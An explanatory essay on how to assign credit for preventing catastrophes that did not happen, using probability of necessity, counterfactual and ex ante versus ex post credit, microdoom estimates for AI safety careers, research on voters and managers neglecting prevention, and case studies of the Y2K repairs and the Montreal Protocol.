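# Assigning credit for preventing a catastrophe that never happened

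## What does it mean to take credit for a catastrophe that did not happen?

Credit for an averted catastrophe is the share of responsibility that a person, organisation or funder can claim when a feared disaster does not happen. Such claims have followed many large prevention efforts. Programmers rewrote date-handling code before the year 2000, and most computers kept working. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many people have worked to prevent their use. More recently, the question of credit has come up in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The worst outcome discussed there is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

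In all these cases people did protective work and the catastrophe did not happen, but it might not have happened even without that work. Assigning credit therefore requires three quantities, none of which anyone can observe. The first is the baseline risk, the probability of the catastrophe if nobody had done any of the safety work under discussion. The second is how much all that work together lowered the risk, and the third is each contributor's share of that reduction.

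Arguments about credit tend to confuse the three. Dylan Matthews, who had written a sceptical article about AI risk as a journalist in 2015, took back that scepticism in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) and praised what the people who worried early had gone on to do. One reader replied that AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models regardless, because customers do not want a black box. This reader questioned whether the worriers had added anything to the research, but did not dispute its value. Another reader thought it plausible that early safety advocates had started the race to build advanced AI sooner, in which case the joint reduction could be negative. Neither reader had to take a view on how dangerous AI would have been with no safety work, though any total depends on it.

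The baseline also depends on what is being subtracted. When that is a single research programme, the baseline still includes the field's other precautions, which drop out if the whole field is subtracted. A published risk estimate may already account for the precautions its author expects people to take, in which case it describes the world with the work included.

### One chance in sixteen

Suppose that a new technology could cause a global catastrophe this century. A researcher discovers how it might go wrong, an organisation uses the discovery to develop a safeguard and persuades manufacturers to adopt it, and a funder pays for the work of both. Together, they reduce the risk from a baseline of 10% to 4%.

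Now picture 100 copies of the world at the start of the century. Without the work, 90 would come through and 10 would not. The work rescues six of the 10, so 96 worlds survive. People who look back from a surviving world know only that they live in one of the 96, and in just six of those did the work make the difference. The chance that it averted a catastrophe in their world is

(0.10 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

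Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is the safety work and the outcome is the absence of a catastrophe.

So the odds are fifteen to one that the researcher, the organisation and the funder averted nothing. Their work was still enormously valuable. If the catastrophe would have killed all eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by six percentage points saved 480 million lives in expectation, meaning averaged over the ways things might have gone. Even if the three had removed the danger entirely, the chance that they averted a catastrophe would have been only 10%, equal to the baseline risk, because in 90 worlds out of 100 there would have been no catastrophe without them.

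Tian and Pearl mention a rule of thumb from the courts. To decide whether an exposure more probably than not caused an illness, courts have often asked whether it at least doubled the risk. Preventive work rarely meets a comparable standard when the baseline risk is low. In the example, the work raises the chance of a safe century from 90% to 96%, a factor of 1.07, and no work can double that chance unless the baseline risk is above 50%. Disputes over past credit are therefore often disputes over the baseline. Someone who puts the baseline at 80%, and thinks that safety work cut the risk to 30%, should conclude after a safe century that there is a 71% probability that the work averted a catastrophe.

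Geoffrey Rose (1985) described the same arithmetic in medicine in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*. Mass measures such as immunisation and seat belts can bring a population much benefit but offer little to each participant, since most "were going to be all right anyway". Rose called this the prevention paradox. An epidemiologist, however, can compare deaths among thousands of people who took a precaution with deaths among thousands who did not. With a global catastrophe, we can observe only one world over one century, and the other 99 copies in the calculation are hypothetical.

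The figure of 6.25% holds on two conditions. The first, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the work never turns a safe world into a catastrophic one. Suppose instead that the safeguard rescues all 10 of the doomed worlds but destroys four that would have been fine. The risk still falls from 10% to 4%, and 96 worlds still survive, but 10 of them now owe their survival to the work, so the chance that it averted a catastrophe rises to about 10.4%. Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's bounds for the example run from 6.25% to exactly this figure. This result is perverse, because the more hazardous safeguard gets more credit in the surviving worlds for the same net benefit. Monotonicity may also fail in practice. Rose recounts a World Health Organization trial in which a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, with a fatal complication rate of only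 about one in a thousand a year, and warns that risks so small may be hard or impossible to detect.

The other condition is no confounding, meaning that no hidden factor affects both whether people do the work and how the century turns out. The invented case meets this condition by assumption, because its 10% and 4% describe the same world with and without the work. Real assessors have to estimate the 10%. If they base it on older technologies that nobody tried to make safe, their estimate may be too low, since people may have left those technologies alone because they were fairly harmless. If the true baseline were 20% instead of 10%, the answer would rise from 6.25% to about 17%.

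### Before and after the fact

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contributor. It is a central idea in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, stated the underlying principle in a passage quoted in *Cooperative or competitive altruism*: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". A person's counterfactual impact can be smaller than their record suggests. In *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so another charity would probably have received the money otherwise, and the fundraiser has done good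 only if the chosen charity uses it better.

When several parties contribute, their counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total benefit. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a donor who gives $1 million after hearing of effective altruism through one organisation and choosing charities on the advice of another. The benefit depended on all three, so each can claim all of it. The same thing happens in the invented case if the safeguard needed the researcher, the organisation and the funder. Each then has a counterfactual impact of six percentage points, and the three claims add up to 18 points, more than the original risk of 10. Counterfactual impact measures what would have changed without one party's contribution, but it does not divide the total into shares. Economists use other tools for that, such as the Shapley value, which averages what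 each party adds over every order in which they might have joined.

Credit also depends on when it is judged. Ex ante credit is for the expected reduction in risk, given what people could know when they did the work. Ex post credit is for what the work turned out to do. In the example, the joint ex ante credit is six percentage points in all 100 worlds, including the four where the catastrophe happens regardless. The joint ex post credit is an entire averted catastrophe in six worlds and nothing in the other 94. The two have the same average across the 100 worlds but differ in each one.

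New evidence can widen the gap between ex post and ex ante credit. If physicists later prove that the feared accident was impossible, the ex post credit drops to zero, while the ex ante credit stays the same, provided that nobody could have known at the time. In principle, enough evidence would settle the ex post question. Tian and Pearl discuss a proposal by the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark to judge causation within the group of people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. They point out that accounting for every relevant characteristic would push the probability of necessity to either zero or one. The 6.25% is the right estimate for an assessor who knows only the two risks and the outcome. A historian with access to the archives may revise it greatly in either direction, but if the world contains real chance, some uncertainty will remain however good the archives are.

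One defender of AI safety work replied to Matthews that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one yet. This is coherent as a claim about ex post credit, but it does not apply to ex ante credit, which a researcher can earn years before the danger is expected.

Judging actions only by their results can also mislead, because it rewards luck. A comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a discussion of how to fund research on making AI do what people intend, points out that an action can have a neutral expected impact and still be bound to turn out either extremely good or extremely bad. For example, a project with a 5% chance of removing a danger and a 5% chance of setting it off has no expected benefit, but it will look heroic in hindsight if it happens to remove the danger.

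### Counting in microdooms

One person's share of such a reduction is tiny, so some writers on AI safety measure it in microdooms. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe in the example is existential, the six percentage points equal 60,000 microdooms. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the movement's online forum, estimates that one microdoom corresponds to saving 8,000 people alive today, which is worth $40 million to a donor who would pay $5,000 to save a life.

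The post estimates how many microdooms a career averts, and the answer depends heavily on the model. If growth from 350 safety workers to 10,000 would cut the risk linearly by ten percentage points, each additional career averts about 10 microdooms. With diminishing returns, and a cut of 20 points once there are 100,000 workers, one more career averts 49. Another model assumes that the existing 350 workers together already reduce the risk by ten points, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of that reduction. The mean worker then averts 286 microdooms and the median worker 31.

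All of these figures divide up an assumed total reduction, so they are no more reliable than that assumption. They also mix average and marginal effects. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* likewise divides the field's assumed chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that this gives an average, while someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal effect, which is the difference one more person makes. A field of 500 probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the marginal effect should be smaller than the average. Readers of the microdoom post added that others might have produced the same research later, and that most research has little lasting effect.

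People who disagree wildly about how many humans might one day live can still compare two projects in microdooms. But one reader noted that two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next decade may still differ a hundredfold in their microdoom estimates, because one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times as long.

### Causing, deserving and encouraging

Someone who says that the researcher "deserves the credit" may mean that the risk would have been higher without this person's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this causal responsibility from moral responsibility, which concerns whether we can properly hold people accountable for what they did. Moral credit is a matter of desert. Joel Feinberg's list of plausible desert claims, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert,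 includes a successful researcher who deserves gratitude for work on a disease. Or the speaker may want to give credit so that other people take up similar work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* draws the corresponding distinction between backward-looking views, on which praise is fitting because of what a person has done, and forward-looking views, on which it is fitting because of the good it brings about.

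A person can easily have one of these kinds of credit without the others. Suppose a rival laboratory would have published a researcher's discovery a month later. The researcher was then replaceable, so their counterfactual impact shrinks almost to nothing, but their skill and effort are unchanged, and so, on most views, is what they deserve. Or suppose a clerk lost a form, and the resulting delay alone averted the catastrophe by keeping the technology off the market through its most dangerous year. The clerk has full causal credit but deserves no praise, and rewarding clerks for losing forms would be a bad policy.

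Which kind of credit matters depends on who is asking. A funder wants to know how much risk the next grant will remove. Past credit helps only as evidence of who does good work, and a century without a catastrophe is weak evidence of that. People choosing a career want to know how much risk their own time will remove, and must also ask who would fill the post if they did not. 80,000 Hours tries to judge its advice against that counterfactual and admits that doing so is often very difficult.

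Prize givers have to decide whether they are rewarding desert or encouraging future effort, since these aims can favour different winners. Once they publish rules, they also create entitlements, so anyone who meets the terms can demand the money, admirable or not. The Stanford encyclopedia distinguishes entitlement from desert because entitlement depends on an institution. Historians need the ex post causal answer, which is whether the world they are writing about was one of the six or one of the ninety. The expected value of the work doesn't help them determine this.

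## Why does successful prevention go unrewarded?

Elections offer a rare way to measure credit for prevention, because governments publish what they spend on it and voters then decide whether to re-elect them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties with those counties' results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Their model controlled for each county's usual support for the party in power, the national mood at each election and the damage from disasters.

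When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Overall, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on this unrewarded spending. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles cut disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. That 1% was $6.7 million and the damage averted was $49.4 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so the researchers added the benefits in later cycles, with deductions for interest and wear, which raised the estimate to about $15. These figures are rough. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle, though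 even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over the projects that the government chose, so the next project would probably return less. Nevertheless, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

The voting data only partly support the obvious explanation, that voters cannot see a flood that did not happen. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, so long delays are probably not the main reason. Very large projects did no better than small ones. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes even though its results are visible. Some of the indifference to prevention may therefore be indifference to public goods of any kind. The estimate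 for preparedness money paid to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

### Do voters want prevention?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the usual conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults, of whom 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked respondents, who were told that any extra disaster spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, to rate imaginary governors running for re-election. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

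People's survey answers may not match how they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked up state referendums that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters passed 82% of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. The difference means little with only 11 cases, but the pass rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public dislikes paying for prevention.

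Both studies can be right. Survey respondents knew which governor had paid for prevention, and referendum voters saw the project on the ballot. In an ordinary presidential election, a voter would have to find out that a levee exists and who funded it. Gilens and colleagues suspect that this lack of information explains why preparedness earned no votes. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, a belief that would give politicians little reason to advertise their prevention work.

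If that is correct, people value prevention but fail to connect it with those who provide it. Neither study tested the remedy by informing real voters about real projects and seeing whether their votes changed. Even a voter who knows that somebody built the levee still doesn't know whether it ever kept a flood from reaching the town.

### Luck and care get the same rating

Managers often know far more about their subordinates' decisions than voters know about a government's, but they too may judge mostly by results. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful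 one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission failed.

In further experiments, participants who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than participants who had none. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The ratings also fit a broader pattern called outcome bias, in which people think better of a medical decision if it happened to turn out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this effect with 692 people, after an original experiment with only 20.

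A manager who pays for an extra safety margin will receive much the same rating as one who skips it and gets lucky, and the lucky one will have spent less. Ratings of a fictional manager are weaker evidence than actual promotions would be, though the NASA participants worked in an organisation where such judgements matter.

Later work suggests that the habit of treating near misses as successes can change. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) traced some of people's poor preparation for familiar hazards, such as hurricanes, to how they had interpreted earlier near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise near misses when the agency's leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. The study analysed records and was not an experiment,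 so the periods when leaders stressed safety may have differed in other ways.

### The capability trap

Poor rewards for prevention can also lead to even poorer ones over time. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how this happens inside companies. It draws on more than a dozen case studies conducted over a decade in industries that included cars, semiconductors and oil, using interviews, observation and company records. The paper covers maintenance and quality control, where failures are small and frequent.

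A factory's output depends on how many hours people work and on what Repenning and Sterman call capability, the amount of usable product each hour yields. Capability decays unless someone services the machines, trains the staff and removes the causes of defects. When output falls below target, the manager can push people to work harder, which raises output immediately, or assign them to improve the process. Improvement work takes hours away from production now and raises output months later, or years later in complex work such as product development.

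Under pressure, most managers in the case studies made their workers work harder. Once workers had no more breaks to give up, they skipped maintenance to find the extra hours. Output rose again, because neglected machines take a while to break. Then came the capability trap, in which capability fell, output dropped below target once more, and managers applied more pressure, leaving even less time for maintenance. The same loop can also help a company, since a plant with fewer breakdowns has more time to prevent the next ones, as long as its managers do not take that time away.

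Managers in the trap seldom realise their mistake, because the results they see seem to confirm their decision. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each worker. Pressure yields two hours of extra effort, and the workers quietly take the other four from maintenance and training. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. The machines fail long after the decision that caused the failures, so the manager is more likely to blame lazy workers than that decision.

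Promotions then strengthen the loop. A company with constant breakdowns depends on people who can rescue a project at the last minute, so it promotes them. A project leader interviewed for the article said of the culture of rewarding heroes, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." Once in senior posts, these rescuers tend to favour people like themselves. Prevention then has fewer defenders, so the company has more crises and promotes more rescuers.

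The best evidence that companies were neglecting worthwhile prevention comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team there built a game that let staff experience in a few hours how planned maintenance first raises costs and then lowers them. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, later adopted the same approach. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

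Du Pont did not assign plants to the programme at random, so those that adopted it may already have been better run. The account of promotions rests on interviews, and the simulations Repenning and Sterman present show that the loop could cause a decline, but not how often it does. Success also put the work at risk. One member of the Du Pont team complained, "As soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme.

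### When success discredits the warning

In the preparedness paradox, successful precautions make the original warning look exaggerated and the precautions look unnecessary, because nothing bad happens. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on an economics blog, applies this to pandemics. If early testing and quarantine stop an outbreak, the people they inconvenienced may doubt there was ever a threat. The post also mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion as exaggerated, although preventive action was one reason the predicted harm did not occur.

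Precautions that partly fail do not have this problem. A commenter on *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, observed that early action seems useful only when it softens a disaster without preventing it: "Valiant failure is valorised over competent success." When a flood ruins one town but levees protect nine others, people can see what the levees did. They have no ruined town for comparison if engineers stop the water upstream and all ten towns stay dry. The post's author accepted that early action can prevent disasters, but was concerned with how precautions look beforehand to a reasonably informed person, which is the standpoint of ex ante credit.

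The faulty inference behind the paradox is easy to find with numbers. Suppose that a warning is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is true, disaster is certain unless someone acts. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the warning was false. But if people act, and their protection is certain to work, nothing will happen whether the warning was true or false. The calm then carries no information, and the chance that the warning was true is still 50%. If the protection had only a 60% chance of working, calm is somewhat more likely after a false warning than after a true one, and the chance that the warning was true falls to

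(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375, or 37.5%.

Some loss of confidence is therefore reasonable when the protection was unreliable. The mistake is to treat the calm as though nobody had acted.

The same calculation is awkward for people who claim credit. A false alarm is also followed by calm, so calm after a warning cannot show that the danger was real. If a few computer systems had failed disastrously in the year 2000, an assessor could have used them to estimate how much harm the repairs had prevented elsewhere. Without those disasters, the assessor has to consider that much of the effort may have been wasted. This objection can apply even when the danger was real, because the response can be ten times larger than needed. The work then deserves credit for averting harm, even though most of the spending achieved nothing.

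The objection also limits how generous a reward scheme can be. A funder who paid for every warning that was followed by calm would also pay for false alarms, and would encourage more of them, since people could earn the reward by warning of dangers that don't exist. A period of calm also doesn't prove that those who did nothing were right. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) points out that a civilisation that ignores asteroids and happens not to be hit will also judge its policy a success.

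A near miss can suggest that the danger was real, but AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, warns that it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a near miss was a warning or a false alarm. Before an accident, safety professionals tend to see warnings, while everyone else may see false alarms. After an accident, most people see warnings, sometimes only because of hindsight.

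The false alarm objection is weaker when the danger recurs often. Floods and storms strike some American counties every year, so Healy and Malhotra could estimate that preparedness pays for itself several times over on average. Fear of false alarms is therefore a poor reason to withhold credit there. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, there is no such average, and a sceptic who withholds credit may not be making a mistake.

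## How can anyone tell that a catastrophe was averted?

To judge a danger that comes only once, an assessor has to estimate what would have happened without the protective work. The assessor can look at people who faced the same danger and did little about it, or use a computer to simulate the world without that work. The year 2000 computer problem shows how much an assessor can learn from comparison, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer shows how much from simulation.

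### Setting the clocks forward

The Y2K computer problem came from storing years as two digits. A program that recorded 1998 as 98 would record 2000 as 00, and might then read it as 1900. Two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and few programmers expected their code to last until the end of the century. By the 1990s they were everywhere, from payrolls and bank records to factory controllers. People feared that many systems would fail on the same night and bring down others that depended on them.

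Nobody knows what the Y2K repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists US estimates from about $100 billion to $225 billion and worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. The $500 billion estimate came from a magazine journalist. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) gives a worldwide range of $300–500 billion but admits that the evidence for it is poor.

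The most direct evidence that the danger was real comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock to the end of 1999 and watched what happened at midnight. Thomas, who had led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, collected examples. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to respond to an attack. Each test compared the same system before and after the date change, so there is little doubt that repairing it averted that particular failure.

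Other tests suggested that such faults were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only about three of those would have malfunctioned in 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. According to the Senate committee, testing in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%. Thomas quotes a British government figure of about seven billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. For that many systems, there would be at least 140 million failures at the forecast rate and about 70,000 at the later one.

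Hundreds of problems still came to light in January 2000 despite the repairs, though the committee judged that none caused serious disruption. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, a stopped pumping station that cut off oil supplies to Istanbul, and a $91,250 bill for a film that a video shop's computer recorded as 100 years overdue. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty Y2K repair. Any estimate of the repairs' benefit should subtract the failures they caused.

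### Italy as a control group

Tests of single machines cannot show whether failures would have spread from one system to another. It helps to look at what happened in places that prepared less. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) used evidence from such places to argue that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 20% of Italians thought the problem serious. Eastern European countries ignored it almost entirely, as did many small firms and schools in richer countries. Taskforce 2000, a British awareness group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet these countries, small firms and schools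 had hardly any trouble. Quiggin, an Australian economist, concluded that "fix on failure", or repairing bugs only after they appear, would have been enough for all but a few critical systems.

This reasoning treats Italy like the untreated group in a medical trial. The comparison fails if Italy benefited from other countries' repairs, did more than it seemed to, or had failures that went unnoticed. Defenders of the spending have argued all three.

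Italian organisations used much of the same software and equipment as American ones, and when suppliers fixed a product for their most anxious customers, the others could get the fix too. Thomas adds that better tools for finding and repairing dates in old programs cut the cost from one or two dollars per line of code to a few cents, which let late starters catch up. The Senate committee also credits multinational companies, which repaired their foreign sites and influenced how well the host countries prepared.

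Comparing two countries can badly understate what preventive work achieved if one country's work also protected the other. Suppose that a careful country and an idle one would each have had 100 serious failures if nobody had acted. Customers in the careful country press software suppliers into issuing corrections, which prevent 80 failures in each country. The careful country then prevents another 18 by working on its own systems. Anyone who compares the two countries will see 2 failures against 20 and conclude that the work averted 18. It actually averted 178, including 80 in the idle country.

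Quiggin replied that the case for the spending had rested on the need to check huge numbers of devices one by one, which borrowed information could not do. He added that less advanced countries relied more on old mainframe computers, so on the standard account they should have suffered most. And if Italy could safely borrow from others, he argued, Australia, which by official estimates spent A$12 billion, should have done the same. That would have been good advice for Australia, but it could not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to pay for the corrections that the rest borrowed. Nobody has measured how many failures these shared corrections prevented in Italy, so the comparison can't show what the worldwide effort achieved. It is better evidence of what one more country gained by spending heavily.

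Italy also spent a substantial amount on Y2K, so it can't really show what happens to a country that does nothing. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body created under the United Nations, which used telephone lines as a rough proxy for the number of digital systems. In 1999 Italy spent about $97 per line on Y2K, half as much as the United States ($195), while Venezuela spent $38. The gap in total spending was probably wider, since American organisations had started earlier.

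Those who did less may still have fixed the systems that mattered most. Quiggin himself notes that Italy repaired only critical systems. The Senate committee suspected that outsiders had underestimated how much work late starters did in the last two months of 1999. Some turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, while others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight. If late spenders fixed the worst systems first, their good results suggest that the later, more thorough repairs elsewhere added little, but not that the first repairs were unnecessary. If so, the critical repairs still deserve credit and Quiggin is right about much of the rest, although American systems were also more interconnected and may have needed more work.

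Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no Y2K incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Companies also had little reason to publicize theirs. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had heard about.

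Quiggin took these surveys as support for fix on failure, since the companies had evidently repaired the faults before customers noticed. An embarrassed company can hide a wrong invoice, but it could hardly have hidden a national blackout. However, fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure in time, and some serious harms are less obvious than a blackout. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. According to Thomas, the error came to light only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

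The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepted that the repairs were a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, partly to sell their services. They still dispute how much of the money went on systems that could have waited, and no government has tried seriously to find out. Australia's official 17-page account of its programme did not compare costs with benefits. The people who have offered answers all had a stake in the question. Thomas had sold Y2K services, the Senate committee was reviewing a campaign it had helped to run, and Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

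On this evidence, the repairs averted many failures, including some dangerous ones. The evidence that they averted a general collapse is much weaker. Thomas thinks the feared chain reaction did not happen partly because the largest companies had repaired the systems that linked them to their suppliers, and partly because systems depended on one another less than people had assumed. Only the first is a reason to credit the repairs, and nothing in the record shows how much each contributed.

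The committee instead defended the spending by arguing that, given the testimony and research available in 1998 and early 1999, doing less would have been too risky. This is a claim to ex ante credit, so the low chip failure rate that emerged at the end of 1999 does not refute it. Quiggin replied that the warning signs had faded well before then. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, yet nobody had reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin therefore put the best estimate of such failures in 2000 at zero, even without further repairs.

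That goes a little too far. If failures are independent, a year with none is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number as high as three. By Gartner's proportions, another five or six failures could have followed. Many large organisations had also done much of their work by 1999. The quiet year was a good reason to spend less from then on, but it could not show what would have happened without the earlier spending.

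### Running the atmosphere without the treaty

All countries share the same ozone layer, so scientists could not measure what the Montreal Protocol had achieved by comparing a protected country with an unprotected one. In this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and similar chemicals. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the surface from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

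Chemists understand these reactions well enough to put them into a computer model of the atmosphere. The model divides the air into boxes and advances in short time steps. At each step it calculates how fast chemicals in each box create and destroy ozone, how much sunlight the remaining ozone absorbs, how that warms or cools the air, and how the resulting winds carry gases into neighbouring boxes. Researchers run the model with emissions that follow the treaty, and again with emissions that keep growing. Everything else is the same, so the difference between the runs is the estimated effect of controlling the chemicals.

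Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and produced 3% more of them each year. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere hardly changed until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, which no one could have predicted by extending the earlier trend. It collapsed because the air had become cold enough for the same kind of reactions that create the Antarctic ozone hole.

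Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added plant damage to the calculation. Strong ultraviolet radiation stunts plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. They estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, enough to warm the planet by an extra 0.5–1.0°C. CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts their direct warming at 1.7°C and the plant effect at 0.8°C, for a total of 2.5°C.

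*Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone* (2025), by a United Nations panel, summarises more recent simulations of the weather without the treaty. In them, jet streams and climate zones shift towards the equator, bringing more rain to India, the Sahel and the Amazon and less to southern Europe and Chile. Each of these studies used a single model, so other models may not reproduce the regional details.

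Researchers can check the run that follows the treaty against observations, because it describes the real world. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), this run matched the observed ozone layer closely outside the tropics. In the tropics, it differed by up to 10 Dobson units (the standard measure of overhead ozone), which is about as large as the loss the treaty had prevented there. Errors that affect both runs equally cancel when researchers subtract one from the other, but the larger differences at higher latitudes are safer evidence.

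Nobody can check the other run this way, and it becomes less certain the further it moves from what scientists have observed. The two main simulations both assumed 3% growth but disagree on timing. Newman and colleagues place the tropical collapse in the 2050s, while Lancaster University reports a worldwide collapse by the 2040s. It is reassuring that both predict a collapse, though Newman and Oman worked on both studies. The temperature estimates are less certain. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, a 2023 assessment, reports large uncertainties because losing ozone also cools the climate and models do not reproduce that cooling well. The plant estimate also assumes that the damage botanists have measured in experiments would follow the same pattern at far higher levels of radiation.

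### How fast would CFC use have grown?

The most important assumption is how fast CFC production would have grown. If it had grown by 3% a year from 1987, it would have doubled by 2010 and reached ten times its original level by 2065. At 1% growth, it would have risen by only a quarter by 2010 and roughly doubled by 2065. At 4%, it would have been 21 times as high by 2065. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even constant production would have kept adding chlorine to the atmosphere for a long time. But the growth rate heavily affects when the ozone layer would have collapsed, and perhaps whether it would have collapsed this century.

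Modellers defend 3% as cautious. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* points out that the gases increased by 3.7–4% a year during the 1970s and 1980s, before the controls. This is a good reason to accept 3% for the first decade or two, but a much weaker one for 2060, because people in the simulated world would by then have lived for decades with a thinning ozone layer and rising ultraviolet radiation, yet would still be making more CFCs every year. Paul Young, who led the 2021 study, said in the university's announcement that "we can hope that we never would have reached the catastrophic world".

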